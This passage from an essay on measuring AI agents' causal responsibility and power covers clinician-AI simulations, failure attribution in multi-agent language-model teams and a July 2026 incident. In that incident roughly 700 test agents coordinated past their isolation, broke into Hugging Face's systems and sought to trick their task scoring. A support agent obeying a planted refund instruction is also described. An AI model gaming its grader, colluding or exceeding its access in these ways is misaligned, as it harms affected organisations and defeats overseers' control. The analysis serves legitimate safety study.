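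Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure on a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both the AI system and the clinician were computer programs. In each of up to 20 rounds, the AI system recommended one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepted it or substituted another. To give the clinician reasons to disagree, the researchers trained the AI system on a version of the simulator in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse than in the actual simulation. A "trust" setting determined how often the clinician accepted a recommendation.

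For each level of trust, the study generated 100 cases in which treatment failed and looked for changes to a single action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. It found 9,197 such alternatives. With trust at 0.6, close to 40% of the AI system's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that a different recommendation would have helped mostly because the clinician would have reacted differently. This is good evidence that, at least in this simulator, an action's total effect can be misleading about the action itself. The 40% does not describe treatment in general, because the sample contains only failures that one change would probably have prevented.

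As trust rose, the average clinician-specific effect fell, and it reached 0 when the clinician accepted everything, even though the AI system's hold over the treatment is then at its greatest. This happens because the simulation records such a clinician's action as "accept" whatever the recommendation, so a new recommendation never changes it. In the model with the doctor, D records the treatment itself, so changing the advice changes D, and the whole effect on the patient runs through the doctor. Complete deference therefore gives an effect of 0 or 1 depending on how we describe the action.

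The agent-specific effect measures power over an outcome, exercised through a person, rather than power over that person. Advice that completely changes what a clinician does therefore scores 0 if the patient's chances stay the same.

In a later paper, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divided an action's total effect into two parts:

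total effect = part carried by the agents' later actions + part carried by the environment.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI system's recommendation at step 10 and the patient later died. Giving vasopressors instead of ventilation at that step would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (45.6%) came from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) from the change in the patient's condition. Dividing the agents' part by Shapley value gives the AI system a larger share than the clinician.

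Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI system may be expected to foresee how a drug affects the patient, but not how the system will respond. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* also divides blame according to what each party could know.

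How the effect is divided between the agents and the environment depends partly on a convention about the order of changes. Suppose that another drug would have saved a patient, but only if the clinician had also responded by watching the patient more closely. Changing only the drug or only the response would not save the patient. The formula changes the agents' responses first, which adds 0, and then the patient's condition, which adds 1, so it attributes the whole effect to the environment. The opposite order would attribute all of it to the agents. Using the Shapley value for this division would avoid favoring either order, but Triantafyllou and colleagues use it only to divide the agents' part among them.

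In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model planner acted only by telling two software agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. The researchers made one agent disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was 0, because it could not move anything itself and the calculation attributed the new route to the agent that took it. A manager who worked entirely through subordinates would score 0 for the same reason. To measure the planner's hold, we would have to change its instructions and trace the effect through the agents that follow them.

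All these calculations also depend on assumptions about chance, because causal models that fit the same observed behavior can differ on what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume we can rank the values of each variable so that a larger random disturbance never moves the variable down the ranking. In a simple game where they knew the true model, using the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate. The sepsis results changed little under five other rankings, but nobody knows the true model for a real clinician.

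### The human's share of a decision

Another approach is to ask how much of a person's behavior we could predict from the machine's output. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share, in the case where the person has the final word, as

human's share = H(X | Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's action and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain we are about the action, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation always settles the action, and 1 if the two are unrelated. On the release board where Ben agrees with the AI system 90% of the time, his share is about 0.47.

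Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that identifies possible targets and leaves a human operator to approve or refuse each attack. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and weighs mistakes the same way the machine does. Sensitivity is how well the operator or machine can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, even though no attack happens without approval. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

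Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An automated aid also classified each item and showed its result as a red or green light. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two aids, and only the last 50 with each aid counted. In the first experiment, 60 students used one aid that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time, and half of the students had an easier task. In the second, 30 students did the harder task with two aids of equal sensitivity, one much more cautious than the other. The more cautious aid caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the sound items.

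| Task and aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task, less accurate aid | 69% | 77% |
| Harder task, accurate aid | 12% | 46% |
| Easier task, less accurate aid | 87% | 85% |
| Easier task, accurate aid | 47% | 60% |
| Harder task, accurate aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Harder task, cautious aid (second experiment) | 73% | 85% |

The predictions put the conditions in nearly the right order, but they were far too low when students with the harder task had an accurate aid. Those students trusted themselves too much and would have made better decisions by obeying the light. A larger human share is therefore not necessarily better. Occasionally ignoring good advice at random would also increase a person's share.

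The measure also cannot separate influence from agreement. Suppose a student with the easier task had covered up the accurate light. The student and the light would each have been right 87% of the time, so they would often have agreed, and the student's share would have been about 78% even though the light had no influence. Showing randomly chosen votes, the remedy suggested for the release board, would work less well here because random lights would give the students reason to stop trusting the aid.

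Strictly, the human's share does not measure power over the person or the outcome. It comes close to showing how much power the aid has over the person's choices if we know that the person agrees because of the advice. It shows less about power over the outcome, because the student's click always decided what happened to the item.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for past events, because we cannot calculate entropies from a single event. One measure compares the probabilities a rational person would reach from all the information with those supported by the machine's information alone and by the person's own information alone. The person's share is 0 if the machine's information alone would have led to the same probabilities as all the information, and 1/2 if both sources support the same probabilities.

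The other measure scores how reasonable the person's action was, as

e^(expected utility of the action − expected utility of the best action).

The best action scores 1, and an action that is worse by one unit of utility scores about 0.37. The score measures how good a choice is, not anybody's power, and it depends on the units. A choice that is worse by one dollar scores about 0.37 if we record utilities in dollars, but almost 0 if we record them in cents.

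### Moves that leave others fewer options

A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path gives no advice, but it does affect what the pedestrian can do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this effect by comparing the robot's actual move with the move that people would normally expect of it. For each, they work out which changes of speed and direction the pedestrian could make in the next moments without a collision. If V is the size of this set of safe options,

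score = (V after the expected move − V after the actual move) / V after the expected move,

with results limited to the range from −1 to 1. In their example, the expected move is to continue at the same speed and in the same direction. By cutting across, the robot leaves the pedestrian with 30% fewer safe options, so its score is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options and the pedestrian a score of −0.1. George and colleagues call positive scores assertive and negative ones courteous.

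This measures power over another agent, in the narrow sense of closing off what that agent could do, rather than power over an outcome. In another example, one agent approaches a second from behind while a third crosses in front of the second. The first and third agents' scores toward the second are 0.2 and 0.1 whether the second brakes and hits the first, speeds up and hits the third, or hits neither.

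The score depends on what people expect. Someone who walks straight ahead without yielding scores 0 where nobody expects pedestrians to yield, but can score above 0 where people do expect it. The score also counts options without weighting them by value. A robot that blocks a third of a pedestrian's possible movements gets the same score whether or not the blocked movements include the only route to the exit.

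Overdetermination is a problem here too. If two agents accelerate toward a stationary agent from opposite sides and leave it no safe option, each of the two scores 0, because the other would have hit the stationary agent anyway. George and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases.

The AI system that advises the doctor would also score 0, even if the doctor always obeyed it, because every treatment remains available. We could count a treatment as unavailable if the doctor would never choose it against the system's advice. But that would require knowing how the doctor responds to advice, which is what we wanted to measure.

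### Information, persuasion and manipulation

An obvious objection to all these measures is that they treat honest and dishonest influence alike. Suppose one adviser gets the doctor to prescribe the drug by reporting a test result the doctor has not seen, another by pointing out something the doctor overlooked in results they both have, and a third by inventing a study. In each case, the doctor would otherwise have withheld the drug, and the patient recovers because of it.

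The scores are the same for all three. In each case, the advice and the decision are both full causes, the advice has its whole effect through the doctor, and every treatment remains available. If the doctor follows each adviser equally often over many patients, the human's share is the same too. The objection therefore succeeds against the measures as they stand.

A defender of causal measures can reply that the model is too small, as it was when it could not distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's. Let N be 1 if the patient needs the drug and 0 otherwise. An honest adviser recommends the drug only when the patient needs it, so A = N. A salesman who works for the manufacturer always recommends it, so A = 1. When the patient needs the drug, both give the same advice, with the same effect. But if half of all patients need it, a doctor who always follows the honest adviser treats every patient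 correctly, while one who always follows the salesman treats only half correctly. Either adviser could change the doctor's decision by changing their advice, so they have equal influence. But only the honest adviser helps the doctor give the drug to exactly those who need it, and we can state that difference in causal terms.

This is a good reply, but it does not cover every kind of manipulation. Suppose an adviser knows the doctor underrates the drug, and invents a study whenever a patient needs it. Again A = N, and every patient gets the right treatment, but the adviser is still manipulating the doctor. We might therefore add a variable for whether the doctor knows how the adviser produced the advice, and call the influence manipulation if that knowledge would change the decision. Under this test, the invented study counts as manipulation. But an accurate report could count too, because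 a doctor prejudiced against computers might reject it on learning that software wrote it. The test could also miss flattery, because a doctor who knows that an adviser is flattering them might give in anyway.

The advisers' intentions don't distinguish the three advisers either, because on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition all three can intend to change the doctor's decision. Asking whether an adviser intends to change it by creating a false belief would miss one who tells the truth but waits to say it until the doctor is too tired to question it.

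We can express each of these differences causally, but deciding whether to include them requires a view about which ways of changing someone's mind respect that person's judgment, and we can't get that view from the equations. A hospital needs such a view if it wants to limit an AI system's power over its doctors, because a limit on every kind of influence would also stop the system from telling them about a dangerous test result. The hospital wouldn't need one if it only wanted to predict how far the system's advice will affect patients.

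## Can these measures find the AI agent behind a failure?

An engineer investigating a failure usually wants to know what to repair, which is a narrower purpose than that of a hospital trying to limit an AI system's power. The failure may come from a team of language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model choose each action. One agent plans the work, another searches the web, a third writes code and a fourth checks the result. If the team gives a wrong answer, the engineer has a log of perhaps 20 or 30 steps and must work out which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call this task failure attribution. It is a good practical test for measures of causal responsibility because the engineer can often change a step and rerun the rest, which isn't possible with a committee's decision.

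### The decisive error

Most work on the task starts from a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's action at step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ′ is the run we get by replacing that action with a correct one. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one is the root cause.

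Suppose a team has to report a company's profit. A researcher agent copies the wrong figure, and a checker agent approves the report without noticing. The report would have been correct if the researcher had copied the right figure, or if the checker had caught the mistake and sent the report back. Both actions are decisive errors, and the rule selects the researcher's because it came earlier.

A decisive error is a but-for cause with two restrictions. First, the replacement has to be a correct action, so a step counts only if it was wrong. This builds a standard of proper behavior into the definition, much as Halpern and Hitchcock did with their ranking of normal situations. Second, only the earliest error counts, which leaves a single but-for cause. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the researcher and the checker each have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the answer key lists only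 the researcher.

The definition also depends on how we treat the steps after the correction. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets them follow from the corrected step, as an intervention on a structural causal model would. If we corrected all the later steps too, the earliest mistake in the log would always be decisive, even if it had no effect on the answer.

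The definition of a decisive error doesn't include the contingencies that Halpern and Pearl introduced. Suppose two researchers each supply a wrong figure, and either figure alone would spoil the report. Correcting one figure still leaves the report spoiled by the other, so the run has no decisive error. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, each mistake is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and under the 2015 version the two together are a cause. Anyone who has to label such a run with a single decisive error must choose between the researchers arbitrarily.

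### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and language models tried to identify both from the logs. The best method found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

Finding the agent is easier than finding the step because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random choice finds the right step in 4.2% of the 58 runs by a hand-built team and in 19.1% of the 126 runs by automatically generated teams. A language model that read each log in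 a single pass found the right step in only 13.5% of the generated runs, which is worse than guessing.

Wang and colleagues did much better by first turning the log into a graph of the dependencies among subtasks, agents and steps. Their method works backward from the subtasks that missed their goals. It checks whether the error at each suspicious step began there or earlier, and it drops errors that the team later corrected. When also given the right answer to the original task, the method found the right step in 29.3% of the hand-built runs and 52.0% of the generated ones.

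Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. The Who&When benchmark records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with complete inputs and the software needed to rerun each system. Their best log-reading method found 17% of the decisive steps when they hid the inputs and the system description, 30% with the full record, and 33% with the ability to rerun steps.

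Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may do no visible damage until much later, when another agent's search returns nothing.

Later in 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* raised accuracy by filtering out details of the run that were unlikely to matter, so that the language model processed only the rest. The table gives the main scores, but scores from different benchmarks are not strictly comparable.

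| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, hand-built team | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, generated teams | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | 72.3% | 50.0% |

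A newer model does not solve the problem by itself. In *ReCast* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read the logs of Who&When and TraceElephant step by step and found the right step in 16% to 32% of runs, depending on the part of the benchmark. More capable models existed by then, so these figures are not an upper limit on what AI can do.

Some of the low scores may come from benchmarks that accept only one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that such benchmarks have made language models look worse at the task than they are. In a run like the one with the researcher and the checker, a method that names the checker has found a but-for cause and still gets no credit. The experts who labeled TraceElephant did not fully agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement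 expected by chance, their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. But their agreement on steps was still far above chance, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain a score of 33%.

One remedy is to plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts a mistake, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Because the original run succeeded, we have good reason to call the inserted mistake a but-for cause without relying on an expert's opinion. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. We should expect this if a later agent could have caught the planted mistake.

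### Running a step again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the cause of a failure by experiment. The method treats a run as a structural causal model in which the language model draws each action at random from those it might take in that situation. To test a step, the software keeps everything before it fixed, samples a new action from the model, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times and compares the new runs' failure rate to the original outcome.

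Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Suppose the agent falls for the instruction 30% of the time and always carries out what it decides.

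| Step chosen again | Share of runs with a wrong refund | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| Deciding to refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |

Restarting a run from the order lookup also reruns the refund decision, so the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here, this rule correctly selects the decision to refund.

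Zhang and colleagues' decisive error replaces the original action with a correct one, whereas Shah's measure replaces it with another attempt by the same model. If the model fell for the instruction every time, every rerun would end in a refund and every step would have an effect of 0, although a correct decision would have prevented the loss. Rerunning steps therefore finds where an agent did worse than usual but misses the mistakes it always makes. Shah's software can also force a particular action or switch to another model partway through, which would expose such a mistake, but then the engineer has to decide what to compare the agent with.

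When several steps cause a failure together, Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among them. The players are the steps, and the value of a set of steps is the chance of failure when those steps keep their actual actions and the model chooses all the others again. In one test, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each went wrong with probability 0.3. Rerunning from the earlier step lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, and rerunning only the later one lowers it to 0.3. These two effects, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61, although the total drop in the chance of failure is only 0.91. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 each, and Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

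That is good evidence that the calculation works when someone has built the causes into an artificial run. Shah did not test how often it finds the right step in real failures, and engineers can use it only where the tools are simulated, since rerunning a real refund would pay the customer again. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) also divides credit among actions by Shapley value, but it keeps random events in the alternative runs consistent with what actually happened, so it comes closer to measuring what each action contributed to this particular failure. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for contributions in the messages that agents pass on and reuse during the actual run, instead of estimating them from altered runs.

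### When a checker misses the error

The methods disagree most about the researcher and the checker. Suppose the researcher copies a wrong figure in 20% of runs, and the checker misses half of the wrong figures it checks. The Shapley value then depends on four probabilities of failure.

| Actions that stay as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| The researcher's | 0.5 |
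| The checker's | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

researcher = (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6

checker = (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3.

The earliest-decisive-error rule identifies the researcher. Shah's point of commitment is the checker's approval because it came later, even though its effect (0.5) is smaller than the researcher's (0.9).

TraceElephant's answer key would also list the checker. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching mistakes, they treat the run as recoverable until that agent misses the mistake. *AgentRx* (2026), a benchmark of 170 failed runs, similarly looks for the first failure from which the run could not recover. This is close to strategic responsibility, which fell mainly on the last bystander at the car accident, who still had the power to prevent a death.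 But Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's role, and only the checker was supposed to catch the wrong figure, though many agents might have noticed it.

The role is needed because the formal definition is too strict. It calls failure inevitable only if every possible continuation fails, but a language model might do almost anything next, including look up the figure again unprompted. Somebody has to judge which recoveries the team could reasonably count on. Both answers are useful to an engineer, because repairing the researcher prevents this kind of mistake and repairing the checker would also catch mistakes by other agents.

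Comparing an agent with its usual behavior causes trouble here too. If the checker missed every error, its Shapley value would fall from 0.3 to 0 and the researcher's would rise to 0.8. It would bear no responsibility, just as a vehicle whose brakes never worked bore none for the crash at the icy junction. If we compare both agents with ones that never make mistakes, each gets 1/2. An engineer who wants to find bad components should use that comparison, or at least compare the checker with a competent one.

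Several newer methods can attribute a failure to more than one agent. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model first to decide whether the whole log shows a certain type of error, such as ignoring the task's requirements, and then to identify the agents that committed it. *ASCon* (2026) also allows for several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps. Listing several agents is fairer than naming one, but an engineer cannot tell from the list whether correcting one agent would have prevented the failure.

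The Halpern–Pearl definition can identify the agents that caused a failure. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the 2015 version to teams of robots and software agents, first finding causes and then assigning degrees of responsibility. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each sender has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A supervisor who never sent a required order to stop can also be a cause, because the model has a variable for the missing message.

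Du and Chen report separately whether each agent broke a rule, and one of their examples shows why. An attacker inside the team waits for a colleague's ordinary message and sends a harmful command only if the message arrives. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the message is a but-for cause and the colleague's degree of responsibility is 1, even though the colleague followed every rule. The colleague could have prevented the harm by staying silent, but had no reason to think so. An attacker can therefore give someone else a high degree of responsibility.

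### Causes outside the team

Sometimes no agent made a mistake. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes a program that handles payment problems. It sees that a payment is still pending, checks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through, but the message reporting it was lost. The customer has paid but never receives the goods.

Sharma simulated 545 cases with known causes, using simple programs in place of language models. Faulty messages caused the loss in 365 of them. A method that could change only the program's own actions attributed the loss to the program in all 365. This was inevitable because the method's causal model had no variable for messages. Correcting the actions the method identified recovered none of the money.

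In 70 of the cases, either of two faulty messages was enough on its own to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never revealed the cause in these cases, but searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair would prevent the loss always did. Such a set is a cause under the 2015 version of Halpern's definition, so the more complicated definition has a practical use here that the but-for test lacks.

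### Many copies of one model

A developer can also run hundreds of copies of the same model at once. Suppose that n agents take part in something and any m of them would have been enough. One agent's choice decides the outcome only if exactly m − 1 of the others take part, so n − m others must drop out first. Chockler and Halpern's formula then gives each agent

degree of responsibility = 1 / (n − m + 1).

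For the unanimous release board, n is 3 and m is 2, which gives 1/2 as before.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the intrusion. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scoring of their tasks worked, so that they could trick it.

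With n = 700, the degree depends heavily on how many agents would have been enough.

| Agents needed (m) | Each agent's degree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 |
| 100 | 1/601 |
| 350 | 1/351 |
| 690 | 1/11 |
| 700 | 1 |

Nobody knows the value of m. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents' joint projects reached milestones that no single agent could have reached, which suggests that m was more than 1. But 533 agents had already been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. A few refusals would probably have changed little, so m was probably well below 700. The value of m also depends on which outcome we ask about, because a small intrusion would have needed fewer agents than one on the scale that occurred.

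The formula assumes that the agents were interchangeable, but they were not. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. It looks like a leader whose choices could have changed the outcome, although by the time of the intrusion it was less active and other agents had become important coordinators. If those agents would have replaced it completely, it had a backup, as Suzy did when Billy also threw his rock, so its degree of responsibility is below 1.

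### One agent or seven hundred

Suppose we treat the 700 agents as a single agent, the model. One variable records whether the model takes part in an intrusion when it has the opportunity. If we set that variable to "no", all 700 copies stay out and there is no intrusion, so the model has a degree of responsibility of 1. The facts are the same as before, but the degree may be 700 times as high. The same difficulty arose with the polluting firms, whose shares depended on whether we counted owners or acts of dumping.

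Even this count is not quite as simple as it looks, because the agents did not all run on one model. In a summary published under the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that an unreleased internal model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Suppose, for illustration, that 665 of the agents ran on the internal model and 35 on GPT-5.6 Sol:

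- If 35 agents or fewer would have been enough, either model could have supplied them, and each has a degree of 1/2.
- If the intrusion needed between 36 and 665 agents, the internal model has a degree of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 0.
- If it needed more than 665, both models were necessary and each has a degree of 1.

One argument for counting the model as one agent is that its copies have the same training, so if one copy had refused, we would have reason to expect the others to refuse too. But this is the backtracking that Ingham and Kolodny rejected in the case of the white voters. If we intervene on one copy alone, the other 699 carry on, except where that copy's messages would have affected them. The copies also did not behave identically. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum page about the report, quotes a passage about an agent that decided not to take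 part because it judged another agent's activity malicious.

Whether it is better to count agents or models depends on what someone can change. An operator who can only shut down agents one at a time needs to count them separately. If 100 agents are enough to keep an intrusion going, the operator has to stop 601 of the 700 to end it. A company that can retrain or withdraw the model changes every copy at once, so it should count models. A figure near 1/700 may be about right as a measure of what one agent controlled.

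However, reporting only the separate figures would be a mistake. If one agent would have been enough, running 7,000 copies instead of 700 would cut each copy's degree of responsibility to 1/7,000, although the intrusion would be just as serious. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs objected to measures that let wrongdoers reduce their responsibility by bringing in more friends, and a developer can add copies very cheaply. If the agents are alike, the Shapley value gives each 1/700 whatever m is, but at least the shares add up to the group's total of 1.

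### Where the developers enter

The model has a degree of 1 because of its disposition, which none of the agents chose. A developer shapes a model's disposition by training it, and decides whether to run the model. OpenAI, but not the agents, could therefore have stopped all the copies at once. If the model's disposition has a degree of 1 for the intrusion, then so does a training decision that would have produced a different disposition.

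The causal model should also include OpenAI's test environment. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the isolation failed. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Working isolation would plausibly have prevented the intrusion, given how much the agents relied on each other's discoveries, but it would take an experiment to establish this. If it would have, the failure of isolation was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. A causal model that contained only the agents' choices would repeat the error in Sharma's simulation and assign the developer no responsibility.

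The investigation cannot supply the missing variables because its terms excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries into serious incidents to establish which motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. To calculate OpenAI's degree of blame, we would also need to know what it could have expected before the test began. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If OpenAI knew or should have known this before July, it had reason to expect that the isolation would fail, and its degree of blame would be higher.

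## What does an agent's power include that its record of causes leaves out?

The strongest objection to the replacement thesis is that power is an ability, which an agent may have and never use, while a record of causes covers only what has already happened. After a failure such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators work out what each agent did, but an agent can have power before doing anything. For example, a customs officer who starts work tomorrow will be able to let shipments through or hold them up before she has dealt with any.

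Peter Morriss developed this view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. He defines power as an ability to bring about outcomes, so having it is different from exercising it. The power theorist Steven Lukes later conceded that his original definition had confused the two. Morriss also warned against confusing power with the resources behind it, a mistake he called the vehicle fallacy. For example, an administrator's password gives its owner no power once someone has changed it.

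Morriss also identified three contexts in which we need a concept of power, which Hayward and Lukes (2012) summarize in *Nobody to Shoot?*. In practical contexts, we want to know what we and other people can do. For example, Brian Barry remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, we want to know whom to hold responsible for outcomes that affect others. In evaluative contexts, we judge a society by how far it protects its citizens from other people's power and gives them the power to meet their own needs.

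A record of causes suits the moral purpose best, because blame mostly concerns the past. When the CIA chooses whom to bribe, it needs someone who can still do something for it, and what that person did before is only evidence of what they can do now. The evaluative purpose also concerns more than what people have done. Abizadeh (2025) recalls in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that John Stuart Mill deplored the arbitrary power Victorian law gave him over his wife. He could refuse to use it, but he could not give it up without a change in the law. A critic of that law would object to the power even in marriages where the husband never used it.

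### Access that an agent has never used

Suppose a company has two AI agents that have only ever renamed files, as instructed, and their logs are identical. One can only rename files, but the other has administrator access to the whole network, including the customer records, and so has far more power.

A supporter of the replacement thesis can reply that the causal model should include a variable for access. Let A be what the agent does, let P be 1 if it has access to the customer records and 0 if it does not, and let L be 1 if the records leak:

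L = 1 if A = copy and P = 1, and L = 0 otherwise.

Both agents renamed files, and nothing leaked. For the administrator agent, P is 1, so changing A to "copy" would cause a leak. Its harmless behavior is therefore a but-for cause of the records staying private, with a degree of responsibility of 1. For the restricted agent, P is 0, so changing A to "copy" would cause a leak only if we also changed P. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives this agent a degree of 1/2, which is high for an agent that could not have leaked anything, but the two agents now have different degrees.

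Unused power does appear in a record of causes if the record includes things that did not happen. This holds whenever an agent could have changed the outcome in the actual circumstances by acting differently, because what it did instead is then a but-for cause of the outcome. Lukes and Haglund (2005) likewise argue in *Power and Luck* that not acting can be a sign of power. One of their examples is the United States' decision not to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change.

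But an agent's omissions are endless. By not interfering, the administrator agent also caused the payroll to stay correct, the backups to survive and the website to stay online. To list all these omissions, we would first have to work out everything the agent could have done, which is its power. Lukes and Haglund accept that we need a rule for which omissions count. Their rule requires that the missing act was feasible and that we could hold the agent responsible for not performing it, so we still need to know what the agent was able to do.

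Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality would shorten the list, but it would remove the unused powers that worry a security team most. Copying customer records is less normal for an agent than renaming files as instructed, so under their ranking the administrator agent's restraint would not count as a cause.

A record of causes also describes only the circumstances that actually held. Suppose the customer records were offline for repairs all week. Copying them was impossible, so the administrator agent's restraint did not cause them to stay private. Yet it would be odd to say the agent lost its power on Monday and regained it on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes competence, as in "He can understand French", from opportunity, as in "He can understand French now that he's sobered up". Morriss draws a similar line between ability and what he calls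 ableness, which also depends on a person's circumstances. The agent kept its ability all week but had no opportunity to use it. A company deciding whether to let the agent keep its access should consider its future opportunities.

### An officer, a firm and a voter

Some of Braham and van Hees's examples test the objection on harms that people caused or tried to cause. In one, a junior officer orders a prisoner's execution while a senior officer says nothing, and each has a causal share of 1/2. But the military code requires the soldiers to obey the highest-ranking officer if orders conflict, so the senior officer could have saved or condemned the prisoner whatever the junior officer said. The junior officer's order took effect only because his superior stayed silent. Forward responsibility would fall on the senior officer alone, because only he could have guaranteed that the execution did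 not happen. Braham and van Hees hold him more responsible because of a difference in power that their causal shares do not contain.

One of the polluting firms, Firm 2, has a causal share of 1/5 but had no power over whether the fish died. Its toxin, T2, could kill them only in combination with Firm 1's T3, and Firm 1 also dumped T1, which was enough alone. That powerlessness depended on Firm 1's choice. Firm 1 could have dumped neither toxin, only T1, only T3, or both. Firm 2's choice would have mattered only if Firm 1 had dumped T3 alone, so if we treat the four options as equally likely, Firm 2 had a 1/4 chance of being able to decide the outcome.

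The voter who supported a harmful proposal when his vote was not needed had no causal share, but he did have power, measured at 3/16 on the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Braham and van Hees suggest that he may be blameworthy anyway. If so, blame depends on what his vote could have caused, which is close to Riker's definition of power as "potential cause".

### Whether blame requires power

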